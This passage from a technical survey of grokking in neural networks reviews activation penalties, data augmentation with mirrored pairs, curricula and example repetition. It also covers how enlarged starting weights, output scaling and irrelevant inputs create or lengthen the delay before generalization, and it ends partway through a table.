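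GeomDR computes a covariance matrix and its eigenvalues for every layer at each step. With $N$ examples, this takes on the order of $Nd^2 + d^3$ operations per layer, and on addition it made the average step about 2.6 times slower. Using a random quarter of the examples removed most of this overhead without delaying generalization, and even 5% was enough. With 1%, or 28 examples, grokking took 35,800 steps. A covariance matrix from 28 examples has at most 27 nonzero eigenvalues, so the penalty misses most of the directions it should suppress.

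### Unified Factored Organizers

Instead of choosing a property such as length or dimensionality, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network to recognize regular activations. This network, a Unified Factored Organizer or UFO, is an autoencoder: it compresses a vector $r_k$ into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it as $\hat r_k$. In one version, $r_k$ holds the activations of a single hidden neuron on all $n$ examples in a batch. The penalty is the average reconstruction error over $K$ such vectors:

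$$R = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^K\|\hat r_k - r_k\|^2$$

The idea is that a memorized solution has few regularities, so its activations are hard to compress. Each activation vector is first rescaled to mean zero and variance one, so the main network can't lower the penalty by shrinking its activations. The penalty starts at zero and grows gradually, because a strong early penalty could prevent the main network from fitting its data. The autoencoder learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular ones instead of forcing the main network to change them.

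On division modulo 97, the fastest version reached 99% validation accuracy in about 12 times fewer steps than the same transformer with weight decay alone, comparing medians over eight seeds. When neither used weight decay, the factor was over 100. These figures count only the transformer's steps, each of which also requires an autoencoder update. The version with one vector per neuron scales badly to large datasets, because the length of each vector depends on the number of examples it covers. Sheppard and colleagues also use vectors that hold a whole layer's activations on one example, whose length doesn't grow with the data.

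### Grouping examples by the structure of the task

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* tests a penalty that contains information about the answer. It uses a contrastive loss, which makes the activations of examples in the same group similar and those of other examples different:

$$R = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{q\in P(i)}\ln\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_q/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

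Here $z_i$ is a projection of the final activation vector for example $i$, rescaled to length 1, and $P(i)$ contains the other training examples in the same group as example $i$. The constant $\tau = 0.1$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

The network was a one-layer transformer without layer normalization, trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1. Without the penalty, all ten runs generalized, after a median of 19,950 epochs. Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, then added two more groupings to this experiment. All runs had a limit of 50,000 epochs:

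| Pairs in the same group | Runs that generalized | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Same sum, $a+b$ modulo 97 | 22 of 30 | 1.25 (at $\lambda = 1$) |
| Same difference, $a-b$ modulo 97 | 14 of 15 | None |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | – |
| Both numbers in the same bands of ten | 1 of 15 | – |
| Swapped pairs, $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ | 15 of 15 | 2.7 |

Random groups control for the effect of adding any contrastive loss. They match the equal-sum groups in size, but the network can satisfy the penalty only by memorizing them. Grouping by difference is wrong for addition, but it uses the same cosines and sines of $a$ and $b$, combined with a different sign. This grouping left generalization almost intact.

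Grouping by magnitude bands, such as 20–29 for $a$ and 50–59 for $b$, blocked generalization almost as completely as random grouping did. The bands form a coherent pattern that a network can learn, but periodic features represent them poorly. Howe concludes that a grouping has to fit the type of features in the generalizing solution. A wrong grouping can be much worse than none, and even the correct one made generalization less reliable than in the baseline, where every run generalized.

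### Stalled seeds and the weight norm

At $\lambda = 1$, results with the correct grouping varied widely between seeds. The fastest run generalized after 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for the same seed without the penalty, but two of ten seeds did not generalize within 50,000. In stalled runs, test accuracy rose only slowly, to 28% in one example.

The penalty raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To isolate the effect of the norm, Howe trained networks without the penalty but forced their norms to follow the same trajectories. None of the 15 runs generalized, and their outputs grew so large that the softmax was almost completely saturated. The correct grouping therefore helped despite the larger norm.

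This suggested keeping the penalty while holding the norm down. The most direct repair, a norm clamp, rescales all the weights of the main network after every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow 45\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}$$

All four repairs removed the stalls:

| Repair at $\lambda = 1$ | Runs that generalized | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 1.25 |
| Reduce the penalty to zero by epoch 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.7 |
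| Lower the penalty when the norm gets too high | 10 of 10 | 2.8 |
| Copy the norm of the baseline run with the same seed | 10 of 10 | 6.6 |
| Hold the norm at 45 | 10 of 10 | 8.6 |

The contrastive loss compares every pair of training examples, which makes each epoch take about 1.5 times as long. The 8.6-fold speed-up in epochs is therefore about 5.7-fold in running time.

The original comparison lacked a run with the norm clamp and no penalty. When Howe added this control, with the norm clamped at about 45, it trained as fast as the run with the penalty. The 8.6-fold speed-up therefore came from the clamp.

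The penalty makes the exact norm less important. For every 10 units above the best norm, ordinary training became about 31 times slower, while training with the penalty became only 1.22 times slower. Below a norm of about 40, ordinary training generalized within hundreds of epochs, while runs with the penalty stalled. These results, from three seeds per norm, suggest trying the clamp alone first, at several norms. The norm of a network that has already grokked is a good starting point, but finding it requires completing a training run first.

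The penalty also stalled runs in other networks, and adding the clamp again fixed this. With layer normalization, only two of five runs generalized when the penalty was used alone, while all five generalized without the penalty, after a median of 6,250 epochs. With both the penalty and the clamp, all five generalized in 1,850 epochs. Part of the benefit again comes from normalization, since the baseline without layer normalization took about 20,000 epochs.

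### Using the penalty briefly or without the answers

Applying the correct grouping only in the first 2,000 epochs, without a clamp, worked on all ten seeds and gave a median speed-up of 2.7. Applying it between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 gave 2.1, and between 2,000 and 10,000 only 1.9. Brief, early use worked better than continuous use, probably because the weight norm has less time to grow, and it also limits the extra computation to the first 2,000 epochs. With GeomDR on addition, by contrast, starting too early slowed the network down.

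Grouping swapped pairs requires only the knowledge that $a+b = b+a$, whereas grouping by the sum requires the correct answers, which the training labels already provide. Grouping swapped pairs was also more reliable, although only 31% of the training examples had their swapped partner in the training set. When the norm was also held at 45, all five runs generalized, with a median speed-up of 17 times. As with grouping by the sum, ordinary training can match this speed when the norm is clamped at its best value.

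Someone who knows that the order of the numbers doesn't matter could also skip the penalty and add a swapped copy of every training pair, with the same answer. This would raise the share of the table used for training from 30% to about 51%. Howe's experiments don't include this control, but more data usually shortens the delay so much that adding the swapped pairs could well beat the contrastive loss.

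## Changing the training data

Enlarging the training set is one of the most reliable ways to shorten the delay before a network generalizes. Experimenters who cannot collect more data can derive new examples from existing ones, or change the order and frequency in which the network sees examples. Derived examples help when they give the network more evidence about the rule it has to learn. Otherwise, adding them can leave the delay almost unchanged.

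### Why there is a minimum

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) compares two solutions a network can learn, one that memorizes the training pairs and one that computes the rule. With weight decay, training eventually favours whichever solution gives confident answers with the smaller weight norm. A memorizing solution has to store every pair separately, so the norm it needs grows with each pair added, while the rule needs the same norm for 1,000 pairs as for 10,000. The two norms are equal at some critical dataset size. Weight decay favours switching to the rule only above that size, and the rule's advantage grows with every further example.

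Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this account in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a small network on addition modulo 59, in runs using 30% to 65% of the table, and its weight norm when it generalized was always between 54.8 and 56.4. More data therefore changed how soon the network reached a solution that generalizes, but hardly changed that solution's norm.

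### How grokking time depends on the amount of data

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, measured the curve for a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the full table has 12,769 pairs:

| Training pairs | Share of the table | Step at which test accuracy reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | Never (below 50%) |
| 1,500 | 12% | Never (below 50%) |
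| About 2,000 | 16% | About 3,500 |
| Well above 2,000 | – | Falls to about 500 |

The network memorized its training set within about 500 steps at every size, so the delay almost disappeared with the largest training sets.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to a much larger sweep, with 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers. With $D$ for the training fraction, $\lambda$ for weight decay, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $H$ for the width, the grokking step was roughly

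$$T_\text{grok} \propto D^{-2.04}\,\lambda^{-0.64}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,H^{-0.27}$$

Doubling the data makes the network generalize about four times sooner, and 41% more data halves the time. Kataria concludes that adding data is the more efficient way to speed up grokking, but the paper compares it with increasing width, which has the weakest effect. Generalization time depends less steeply on weight decay than on data, but weight decay can be varied over a far wider range. The fit predicts an 11-fold speed-up from increasing the training data from 30% to 97% of the table, and an almost ninefold speed-up from raising weight decay from 0.1 to 3, which requires no extra resources. Most settings had a single seed, and the fit leaves out the 59 runs that never generalized, so it may understate how much a lack of data hinders generalization.

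The formula also averages over a wide range and fails close to the minimum. On permutations, Power and colleagues measured a 40–50% increase in time for one percentage point less data near 25–30% of the table, which corresponds to an exponent of about −10 instead of −2. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) predicts this kind of steepening with a theoretical model in which grokking time is proportional to $1/(D-D_c)$ and becomes infinite at the critical size $D_c$. To match the permutation result, $D_c$ would need to be about 24%. Power and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which would mean extremely long waits but no strict minimum.

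Experiments with a limited number of steps can't settle which is right. Singh and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition with 25% of the table or less and call generalization below that threshold impossible without a teacher network, but they trained for at most 30,000 steps. Manir and Rupa trained on only 20% of a similar table to produce grokking, because networks trained on larger shares generalize without the delay. A reported minimum therefore applies only to the step limit and other settings used. For example, weight decay alone more than halved the data that Power and colleagues needed to generalize within 100,000 steps.

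How model size affects the minimum amount of data is also unsettled. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that wider transformers needed less data on modular addition, but Zhu and colleagues found that larger models needed more on film reviews. Adding data beyond that minimum raised accuracy on the reviews but didn't save time, as the network still took around 400,000 steps to reach the higher accuracy.

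### More examples of what?

Increasing the modulus while training on half of the table adds examples, but it also changes the task. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) separated these two effects by keeping the modulus at 31 and adding examples in other ways. In one version, the network learned two to four separate copies of the addition table, each with its own symbols. In another, several symbols stood for the same number, which multiplied the number of training pairs without adding new arithmetic.

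Neither version changed the delay much. It was 18–34% longer with copies and 10–16% shorter with aliases. A prediction based on the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four. In both versions the training set grew along with the table it came from, so the network still saw about half of the table. The fraction of the table used for training seems to affect the delay more than the number of examples does.

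How the examples are written can matter just as much. Gomezjurado Gonzalez varied the number base in the Collatz task and counted how many distinct training integers a transformer needed to reach 90% accuracy within 30,000 steps:

| Base | 6 | 12 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers needed (mean of two seeds) | 410 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 5,500 | 6,200 | 7,300 |

The three easy bases are divisible by 3, which simplifies the carries in $3n+1$. Each digit $d$ receives a carry $c$ of 0, 1 or 2 from the digit to its right and passes on the whole part of $(3d+c)/b$, where $b$ is the base. In base 8, the digit 5 passes on 1 if it receives 0, because $15/8$ is less than 2, but it passes on 2 if it receives 1, because $16/8 = 2$. A change in the last digit can therefore travel through the whole number. In base 6, $3d$ is always at least 3 below the next multiple of 6, so adding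 a carry of at most 2 never reaches it. The carry passed on depends only on the digit itself, which gives the network a simpler rule to learn.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted this ordering before training, and it changed as expected for $5n+1$, where bases divisible by 5 became easy. For tasks that write numbers as digits, trying another base is therefore a simple alternative to collecting more data. This doesn't apply to the usual modular tasks, which represent every number as a single symbol.

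### Adding mirrored pairs

Addition gives the same answer in either order, but this symmetry isn't built into a network that reads $a$ and $b$ in separate positions. The network can learn that 50 + 60 is 13 modulo 97 and still give a different answer for 60 + 50. Adding $(b,a)$ to the training set for every $(a,b)$ in it trains the network on both orders.

At a training fraction of 30%, the modulo-97 table provides 2,823 training pairs. About 29 of them are doubles such as (5, 5), which have no separate mirror image. Of the other 2,794, about 30% already have their mirror image in the training set, so the augmentation adds 70% of them, or about 1,956 new pairs. In general, a fraction $f$ grows to

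$$1-(1-f)^2 = 2f - f^2$$

which is 51% for $f = 0.3$. By Kataria's formula, that much additional data would make the network generalize about three times sooner. This assumes that a mirrored pair is as useful as a random one, which is probably too optimistic. Some networks gain nothing at all. The attention-free networks of Manir and Rupa add the two embeddings together before processing them, so $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ are already the same input.

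Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, tested the method on a transformer with two blocks. They added the mirrored pairs to each batch and counted steps to 99% test accuracy, up to a limit of 100,000:

| Operation modulo 97 | Original training pairs | Steps without mirrored pairs | Steps with them |
|---|---|---|---|
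| $a+b$ | 5,000 | 27,167 | 10,171 |
| $a+b$ | 4,000 | 15,359 | 31,699 |
| $a\cdot b$ | 5,000 | 32,839 | 7,419 |
| $a\cdot b$ | 4,000 | Not reached | 31,419 |
| $a^2+b^2+a+b$ | 5,000 | 3,374 | 1,014 |
| $a^2+b^2+a+b$ | 4,000 | Not reached | 63,549 |
| $a^3+b^3+a+b$ | 3,000 | 48,769 | 33,879 |
| $a^2+b^2+ab$ | 9,000 | 1,859 | 2,989 |

The method usually helped, and on two tasks the network generalized from 4,000 pairs only with it. With 3,000 pairs, the network didn't learn addition or multiplication with or without the method.

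The size of the gain is very uncertain. On addition with 5,000 pairs, the baseline's standard deviation was larger than its mean. In another of the paper's experiments, a baseline with the same data took only 11,647 steps, and the gain almost disappears when compared with that baseline. The weight decay was 0.1, which is low for a transformer trained with AdamW. Mirrored pairs also make each batch larger.

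Augmentation can contaminate the test set too, because the mirrored pairs come from the part of the table kept for testing. Park and colleagues don't say whether they removed these pairs from the test set. With 3,000 training pairs, a network could score about 32% on the original test set just by remembering the mirrored pairs. So the reported rise in final accuracy on addition, from 34% to 53%, is weak evidence of better generalization. Leakage on this scale can't explain the runs that reached 99%. Mirroring the training pairs first and testing only on the remaining pairs would prevent it.

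### Reusing the part that combines the numbers

The same paper gives a mathematical reason for transferring weights between operations. Any operation that doesn't depend on the order of its inputs can take the form

$$a\circ b = \psi\bigl(\phi(a)+\phi(b)\bigr)$$

where $\phi$ plays the role of the embedding and $\psi$ that of the output layer. Addition and multiplication need different $\phi$ and $\psi$, but the step in between is a sum in both cases. Park and colleagues therefore copied the middle layers from a trained network, froze them, and trained the rest on 5,000 pairs of a new operation:

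| New operation | Middle layers from | From scratch | With transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a\cdot b$ | $a+b$ | 20,367 | 3,939 |
| $a+b$ | $a\cdot b$ | 11,647 | 1,087 |
| $a-b$ | $a/b$ | 38,879 | 2,115 |
| $(a+b)^3$ | $a+b$ | Not reached | 479 |

These gains are larger and more consistent than those from mirrored pairs, although the step counts exclude training the first network. The last row conflicts with Furuta and colleagues' experiments, where middle layers trained on addition never worked for $(a+b)^3$. Their transformer had one block instead of two, so the theory evidently doesn't guarantee that a particular network will divide the computation this way.

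The formula also extends to longer sums with the same $\phi$. An embedding learned on $a+b$ let a network learn $a+b+c$ from 10,000 of the more than 900,000 possible examples. Without the embedding, the network reached only 32% accuracy.

### Added facts for multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question requires combining several facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should be able to infer the year Barack's wife was born. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on random made-up facts of this kind and some of the inferences from them. The ratio of inferred facts to stored facts, $\phi$, influenced how the network generalized far more than the amount of training data alone did.

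Their explanation again compares the resources each solution needs. With $A$ stored facts, a memorizing network has to hold all of them plus every inferred fact, for a total of $A(1+\phi)$. A network that chains two facts needs one copy of the stored facts for the first hop and at most one more for the second, or at most $2A$ in all. At $\phi = 0.5$, chaining saves little or nothing. At $\phi = 18$, memorizing takes at least 9.5 times as much storage as chaining.

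At a ratio of 7.2, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps but needed around 50 times as long to answer new questions almost perfectly. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the set of facts at a constant ratio, the gap between fitting the training data and answering new questions well stayed the same in epochs, but total computation increased because each epoch contained more steps.

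Raising the ratio did not teach the network to chain facts that had appeared only on their own in training, even after two million steps. The network stores facts for the second hop of a chain in its later layers, and training does not push it to store a fact there unless some inference uses that fact. It did generalize to such facts on comparison questions, where it can look up both facts in the same layers.

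Real collections of questions have far too few inferences. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, started from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia with a ratio of about 0.5. They used language models to write additional facts and questions, which raised the ratio to 8 for comparisons and 6.25 for chains of facts. A small transformer trained from scratch then gave these accuracies:

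| Type of question | Original data, unused facts | With added data, familiar facts | With added data, unused facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Chain of facts | 3% | 93% | 7% |

"Unused" facts appeared in training but in none of the training inferences. The results closely match those on the made-up data, with success on comparisons and almost complete failure on chains. The abstract's 95–100% figure therefore describes only part of the benchmark, and it applies to facts reduced to short triplets. With full paragraphs, the gains on unused facts were modest.

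The experiment doesn't show that the ratio caused the improvement, because the number of comparison questions also rose from 60 to 8,000 and the number of facts from 120 to 1,000. The reported scores are the best of three seeds. Abramov and colleagues also suggest that adding false facts can strengthen reasoning, but they report no comparison of true and false additions.

Leakage is a more serious concern. The prompt told the language model not to repeat the examples it was shown, but the paper describes no check against the test questions, so the model could have produced a place from the test set undetected. The added data averages 16 comparison questions per place, so a test fact about that place would no longer count as unused. Matching exact names would miss some cases, because the paper's own examples contain both "Louvre Museum" and "Paris Louvre Museum". A proper check would standardize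 the names and remove any added fact or question that involves a test fact. The 7% on chains suggests that leakage wasn't widespread there, but the 96% on comparisons should be checked this way.

### Changing the order of the examples

A curriculum presents the training data in a planned order, usually with the easier examples first. The most direct test on grokking comes from a personal project page, *Grokking and the Fourier Manifold*, and seems to rest on one run per setting. The task was addition modulo 59 with 30% of the table. The author combined three curricula with a penalty that pushes the embeddings toward five Fourier frequencies. These are the epochs needed to grok:

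| Curriculum | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stalled past 55,000 | 1,416 |
| Basic frequencies first | 29,819 | 10,055 |
| Examples most relevant to the task first | 12,559 | 10,059 |
| Smaller modulus first | 37,963 | 15,246 |

Every curriculum got the stalled run to generalize, but each made the network with the strong penalty take at least seven times as long. The page attributes the slowdown to a conflict between restricted data and the penalty. However, five of the eight penalized runs with the first two curricula generalized between epochs 10,050 and 10,117, despite very different penalty strengths. A simpler explanation may be that these runs could not generalize until the curriculum released the rest of the data. If so, a shorter first phase would remove most of the slowdown, though a network that could already generalize from the full training set would still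 gain nothing from having examples withheld.

A skewed mix of examples can help throughout training. In *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), transformers did best when small numbers were overrepresented, even though the test used all numbers equally. Making all answers equally common worsened the results. The networks sort pairs of numbers by the divisors they have learned so far and give each group its most common answer. With natural frequencies, that answer is the smallest in the group and usually correct, an advantage that disappears when all answers are equally common.

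### Repeating examples

The benefit of more distinct examples seems to conflict with the main result of Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*. They fixed the total number of examples a transformer processed and varied how many of these were different. On multiplication modulo 67, with inputs up to one million and a total of 600 million examples, the average accuracies were:

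| Distinct examples | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million | 100 million | Almost all distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4% | 40% | 60% | 5% | 3% |

Some repetition was necessary to learn the task within this budget, but too small a set led to overfitting. Charton and Kempe avoided this trade-off with *two-set training*, which repeats a small random subset often and the remaining examples rarely. On greatest common divisors, they drew a quarter of all examples from a subset of 50,000, so the network saw each of these about 3,000 times. With 100 million distinct examples in total, the number of divisors it predicted correctly rose from 27 to 69 out of 100.

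Choosing the repeated examples carefully brought little or no improvement over choosing them at random. However, networks failed to learn unless each batch mixed examples from both sets.

These experiments don't justify removing examples from a grokking run. Charton and Kempe point out that their networks showed no delay and trained on millions of examples, rather than the thousands used in grokking experiments. A typical grokking experiment already repeats each example many times. The transformer that learned addition modulo 97 in about 3,000 steps, with batches of 512, had trained on each of its 3,760 training pairs about 400 times by then. It lacked distinct pairs. Two-set training might still change the delay by making the network memorize some pairs earlier than others, but Charton and Kempe know of no test of it on grokking.

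## Provoking, lengthening or blocking delayed generalization

Researchers sometimes delay generalization on purpose, usually by enlarging a network's starting weights and shrinking its training set. This produces grokking curves on images, text and molecules. Many of the same settings affect these delays and those on modular arithmetic, but the two probably don't have exactly the same cause.

Papers on this subject often speak of "inducing" or "suppressing" grokking, which blurs three different aims:

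- **Creating a delay** on a task that normally has none. This tests whether a theory of grokking holds outside arithmetic, and provides new tasks for trying out remedies.
- **Lengthening a delay** that already exists. If a theory has found the cause, more of that cause should lengthen the delay by a predictable amount.
- **Blocking generalization** altogether. This tests whether some ingredient is necessary, and shows which settings to avoid.

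"Suppressing" grokking is especially ambiguous, because it can mean either making a network generalize immediately or preventing it from ever generalizing. Lengthening the delay and blocking generalization are also hard to tell apart in a run with a fixed number of steps.

### Enlarging the starting weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues multiplied all the starting weights by a constant and trained on a small part of each dataset:

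| Task | Network | Training examples | Scale of starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Three-layer ReLU network | 1,000 | 9 | Delay that depends on weight decay |
| IMDb film reviews | Two-layer recurrent network | 1,000 | 6 | Fits the training data within 100 steps, starts to generalize around step 1,000 |
| QM9 molecules | Graph network | 200 | 3 | Test loss drops sharply around step 10,000 |

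With the standard starting scale, these tasks showed no such delay. However, the comparison on film reviews is confounded by weight decay, which was 1 in the delayed run and 0 in the standard run.

Enlarging the weights and shrinking the training set both matter for delaying generalization. With the full set of reviews or a large set of molecules, training and test error rise and fall at similar weight norms, so enlarging the weights can't make test error fall later than training error. On MNIST, more data widens the range of norms at which the network generalizes.

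On MNIST, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay between 0.1 and 1, as expected if the delay is the time decay takes to shrink the weights. At the learning rate used, decay alone would take about 22,000 steps to shrink weights enlarged ninefold back to their original size at a decay of 0.1, and 2,200 steps at a decay of 1. With much weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than this rule predicts, so something other than explicit decay must have helped. The molecule network generalized late even without weight decay.

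In a small regression task, a student network learned from 100 examples to copy the outputs of another network with random weights. How quickly it generalized, if at all, depended on weight decay and the size of its starting weights. When the starting weights were twice the usual size, the student didn't generalize within 100,000 steps if there was no weight decay. It generalized slowly with a decay of 0.03 and quickly with a decay of 1. When the starting weights were half the usual size, it always generalized quickly.

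Liu and colleagues also removed a delay in generalization by controlling the weight norm. They reduced a one-layer transformer's starting weights to 0.8 times their usual size, then trained it on addition modulo 113, rescaling the weights after each step to keep their norm constant. Training and test accuracy rose almost together.

These results don't explain why large weights delay generalization. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a ReLU network without bias terms can represent the same classifiers at every weight norm. The explanation therefore has to come from how training moves the weights.

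### Scaling the outputs instead

Large weights produce large outputs, and large outputs keep a network in lazy training for longer. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* tests this explanation by scaling the outputs directly and leaving the starting weights alone. The recipe is to replace the network's output $f(x,\theta)$ and learning rate by

$$\tilde f(x,\theta) = \alpha\,\bigl[f(x,\theta) - f(x,\theta_0)\bigr] \qquad\qquad \eta = \frac{\eta_0}{\alpha^2}$$

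where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights. Subtracting the initial output keeps a large $\alpha$ from amplifying the random outputs of the untrained network.

A model with one weight shows the effect. Let $f = w^2$, starting at $w = 1$, and suppose the scaled output has to reach 1:

$$\alpha = 1:\quad w^2 - 1 = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; w = 1.414 \qquad\qquad \alpha = 100:\quad 100\,(w^2-1) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; w = 1.005$$

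The gradient of $f$ is $2w$. In lazy training, such gradients are the features of the equivalent linear model. This gradient grows by 41% in the first case but only 0.5% in the second. A network with a large output scale can therefore fit its training data while its features hardly change.

The learning rate must be multiplied by $1/\alpha^2$ because $\alpha$ enlarges both the gradient and the effect of each weight change on the output. With this correction, networks with different $\alpha$ initially fit their data at the same speed, but the weights move only $1/\alpha$ times as fast. With Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, dividing the learning rate by $\alpha$ should be enough.

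In a two-layer network, doubling the weights has roughly the same effect as multiplying the outputs by four. The output scale can also cancel the effect of large weights. On MNIST with enlarged starting weights, an output scale of 0.0001 removed the delay. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, a scale of 0.15 almost removed it, and larger scales lengthened it. Weight decay had the opposite effect in that transformer:

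| Output scale $\alpha$ | Weight decay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Long |
| 0.5 | 5 | None |
| 1.4 | 5 | Long again |

If $\alpha$ is extremely large, the network stays a linear model on its initial features. On tasks where those features are inadequate, this prevents generalization instead of delaying it.

The effect of the recipe also depends on the labels and the amount of data. In one experiment, the inputs were random and the labels were patterns ranked by how easily the initial features could fit them. The network generalized immediately with the easiest pattern, late with the 70th, and never with the 100th. On a task with a quadratic target, the network failed to generalize with 50 examples, generalized late with 120, and showed no delay with 500. Creating a delay on a new task therefore requires finding a middle range in which the initial features are inadequate but there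 is enough data to learn better ones.

### A theorem on early and late training

Lyu and colleagues proved that large starting weights and a small weight decay together produce a sharp change in the solution. Their theorem covers networks whose outputs grow as a fixed power of the weights, as in the ReLU example above, but it requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU itself. The network's output must start at zero. If the starting weights are $\alpha$ times some fixed vector and the weight decay is $\lambda$, the change happens near the time

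$$t^* = \frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}$$

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The proof assumes that $\alpha$ grows without limit while $\lambda$ shrinks as a power of $\alpha$.

Before $t^*$, the weights are close to $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ times the fixed vector, so they shrink while keeping almost the same direction. Because their norm is large, small changes of direction have a large effect on the output, much as they would with a large output scale. The network can therefore fit the training data as a linear classifier on its initial features. Training selects the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training points.

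At $t^*$, the factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ has fallen to 1 and the amplification is gone, so the network has to change its features. Soon afterwards, its weights satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin that the whole network can achieve, though these conditions don't guarantee that it has reached that margin. The transition is sharp because its duration becomes negligible compared with $t^*$ as $\alpha$ grows.

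The formula has the same form as the ridge regression bound, so the delay again grows only logarithmically with the starting scale. Increasing the scale from 10 to 100 doubles the delay.

Lyu and colleagues tested these predictions on addition modulo 97, using a two-layer ReLU network, plain gradient descent and a weight decay of 0.0001. The network fitted its training data within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. Increasing the starting scale from 1 to 100 lengthened the delay, as did lowering the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually. When they varied the starting scale, they initialized the output layer to zero because large random outputs would have made training unstable.

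In another experiment, a model was trained to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted those entries within about ten steps but filled in zeros everywhere else. The error on the missing entries dropped only after about a million steps. The formula gives a $t^*$ of about 230,000 steps for these settings, which is the right scale but not an accurate prediction.

The theorem doesn't imply that the late solution generalizes better. In another experiment, the early solution was a linear classifier that spread its weight over many inputs, and the late one concentrated it on a few. When the labels depended on only three of 100,000 inputs, test accuracy was poor early on and later rose to 100%. Test accuracy instead started out perfect and later fell to nearly 50% when the classes were far apart along a direction that involved many inputs, which Lyu and colleagues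 call *misgrokking*. Saving the best network along the way guards against this drop when training with weight decay continues long past memorization.

### A delay that remains after tuning the scale

Tuning the scale of the starting weights did not remove the delay on modular addition, which suggests that oversized starting weights are not its only cause. Xu and colleagues, who developed GrokTransfer, tried 15 starting scales between 0.1 and 1.5 times the default, together with five learning rates and seven weight decays. With one-hot inputs, the network still generalized late under the best combination, which was a scale of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 5.

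This is a strong counterexample because the network had three layers and no bias terms, so reducing each layer's weights to a fifth of their usual size makes the outputs 125 times smaller. That should have taken the network well out of lazy training. But Xu and colleagues chose the settings that reached 90% validation accuracy soonest, and another combination might have generalized later but with a shorter delay.

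They also measured how much the network's kernel, which describes its features in the linear approximation, changed from one epoch to the next. The changes looked similar for all four embeddings, although only the Fourier embedding removed the delay completely. This evidence is weaker because the measure captures how much the features change, not whether they become more useful.

The Fourier result fits the other part of the lazy-training explanation, that the delay depends on how well the initial features suit the task. Unsuitable features can take a long time to replace even if they are free to change from the start.

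### Irrelevant inputs and weak signals

Adding useless inputs lengthens the delay without changing the network's starting scale. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, call this *concealment*. They added 10, 20, 30 or 40 random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks modulo 7 and trained a network with one hidden layer. The gap between fitting the training data and generalizing grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits, but they tested too few lengths to rule out other steep curves. With 40 random bits, practically every example has its own pattern, which the network can memorize instead of learning the arithmetic.

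Miller and colleagues also created delays in models without hidden layers. A linear regression grokked when they added three irrelevant features and gave each a starting weight of 0.9, compared with 0.0005 for the useful feature. Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples, grokked with ordinary starting values. Removing the penalty on complexity eliminated the delay in both kinds of model.

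In other models, irrelevant inputs can cause a delay without any penalty. Gning and Dohmatob worked out when this happens in their model with one weak but reliable feature. That feature equals $\varepsilon y$, where $y$ is the label (1 or −1) and $\varepsilon$ is small. The other $d$ features are random noise. The model is

$$f(x) = u\,v\,x_1 + w_1z_1 + \dots + w_dz_d$$

where $x_1$ is the reliable feature and the $z_i$ are the noise. Its contribution to the correct answer is $\theta = \varepsilon uv$, which starts at a small value $\theta_0$ and has to grow toward 1. The product $uv$ grows slowly because the feature is weak, $u$ and $v$ start small, and the noise weights soon leave little error to learn from.

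With $n$ training examples, $n > d$, and $\rho = 1 - d/n$, the time needed to reach a given test accuracy is approximately

$$T \approx \frac{1}{2\varepsilon\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta_0-\beta)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\beta-\delta)} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon\rho}$$

Here $\delta$ is the value that $\theta$ must reach for the chosen accuracy. The formula gives these times for 95% accuracy with 400 examples:

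| Signal $\varepsilon$ | Noise features $d$ | Start $\theta_0$ | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Time to 95% |
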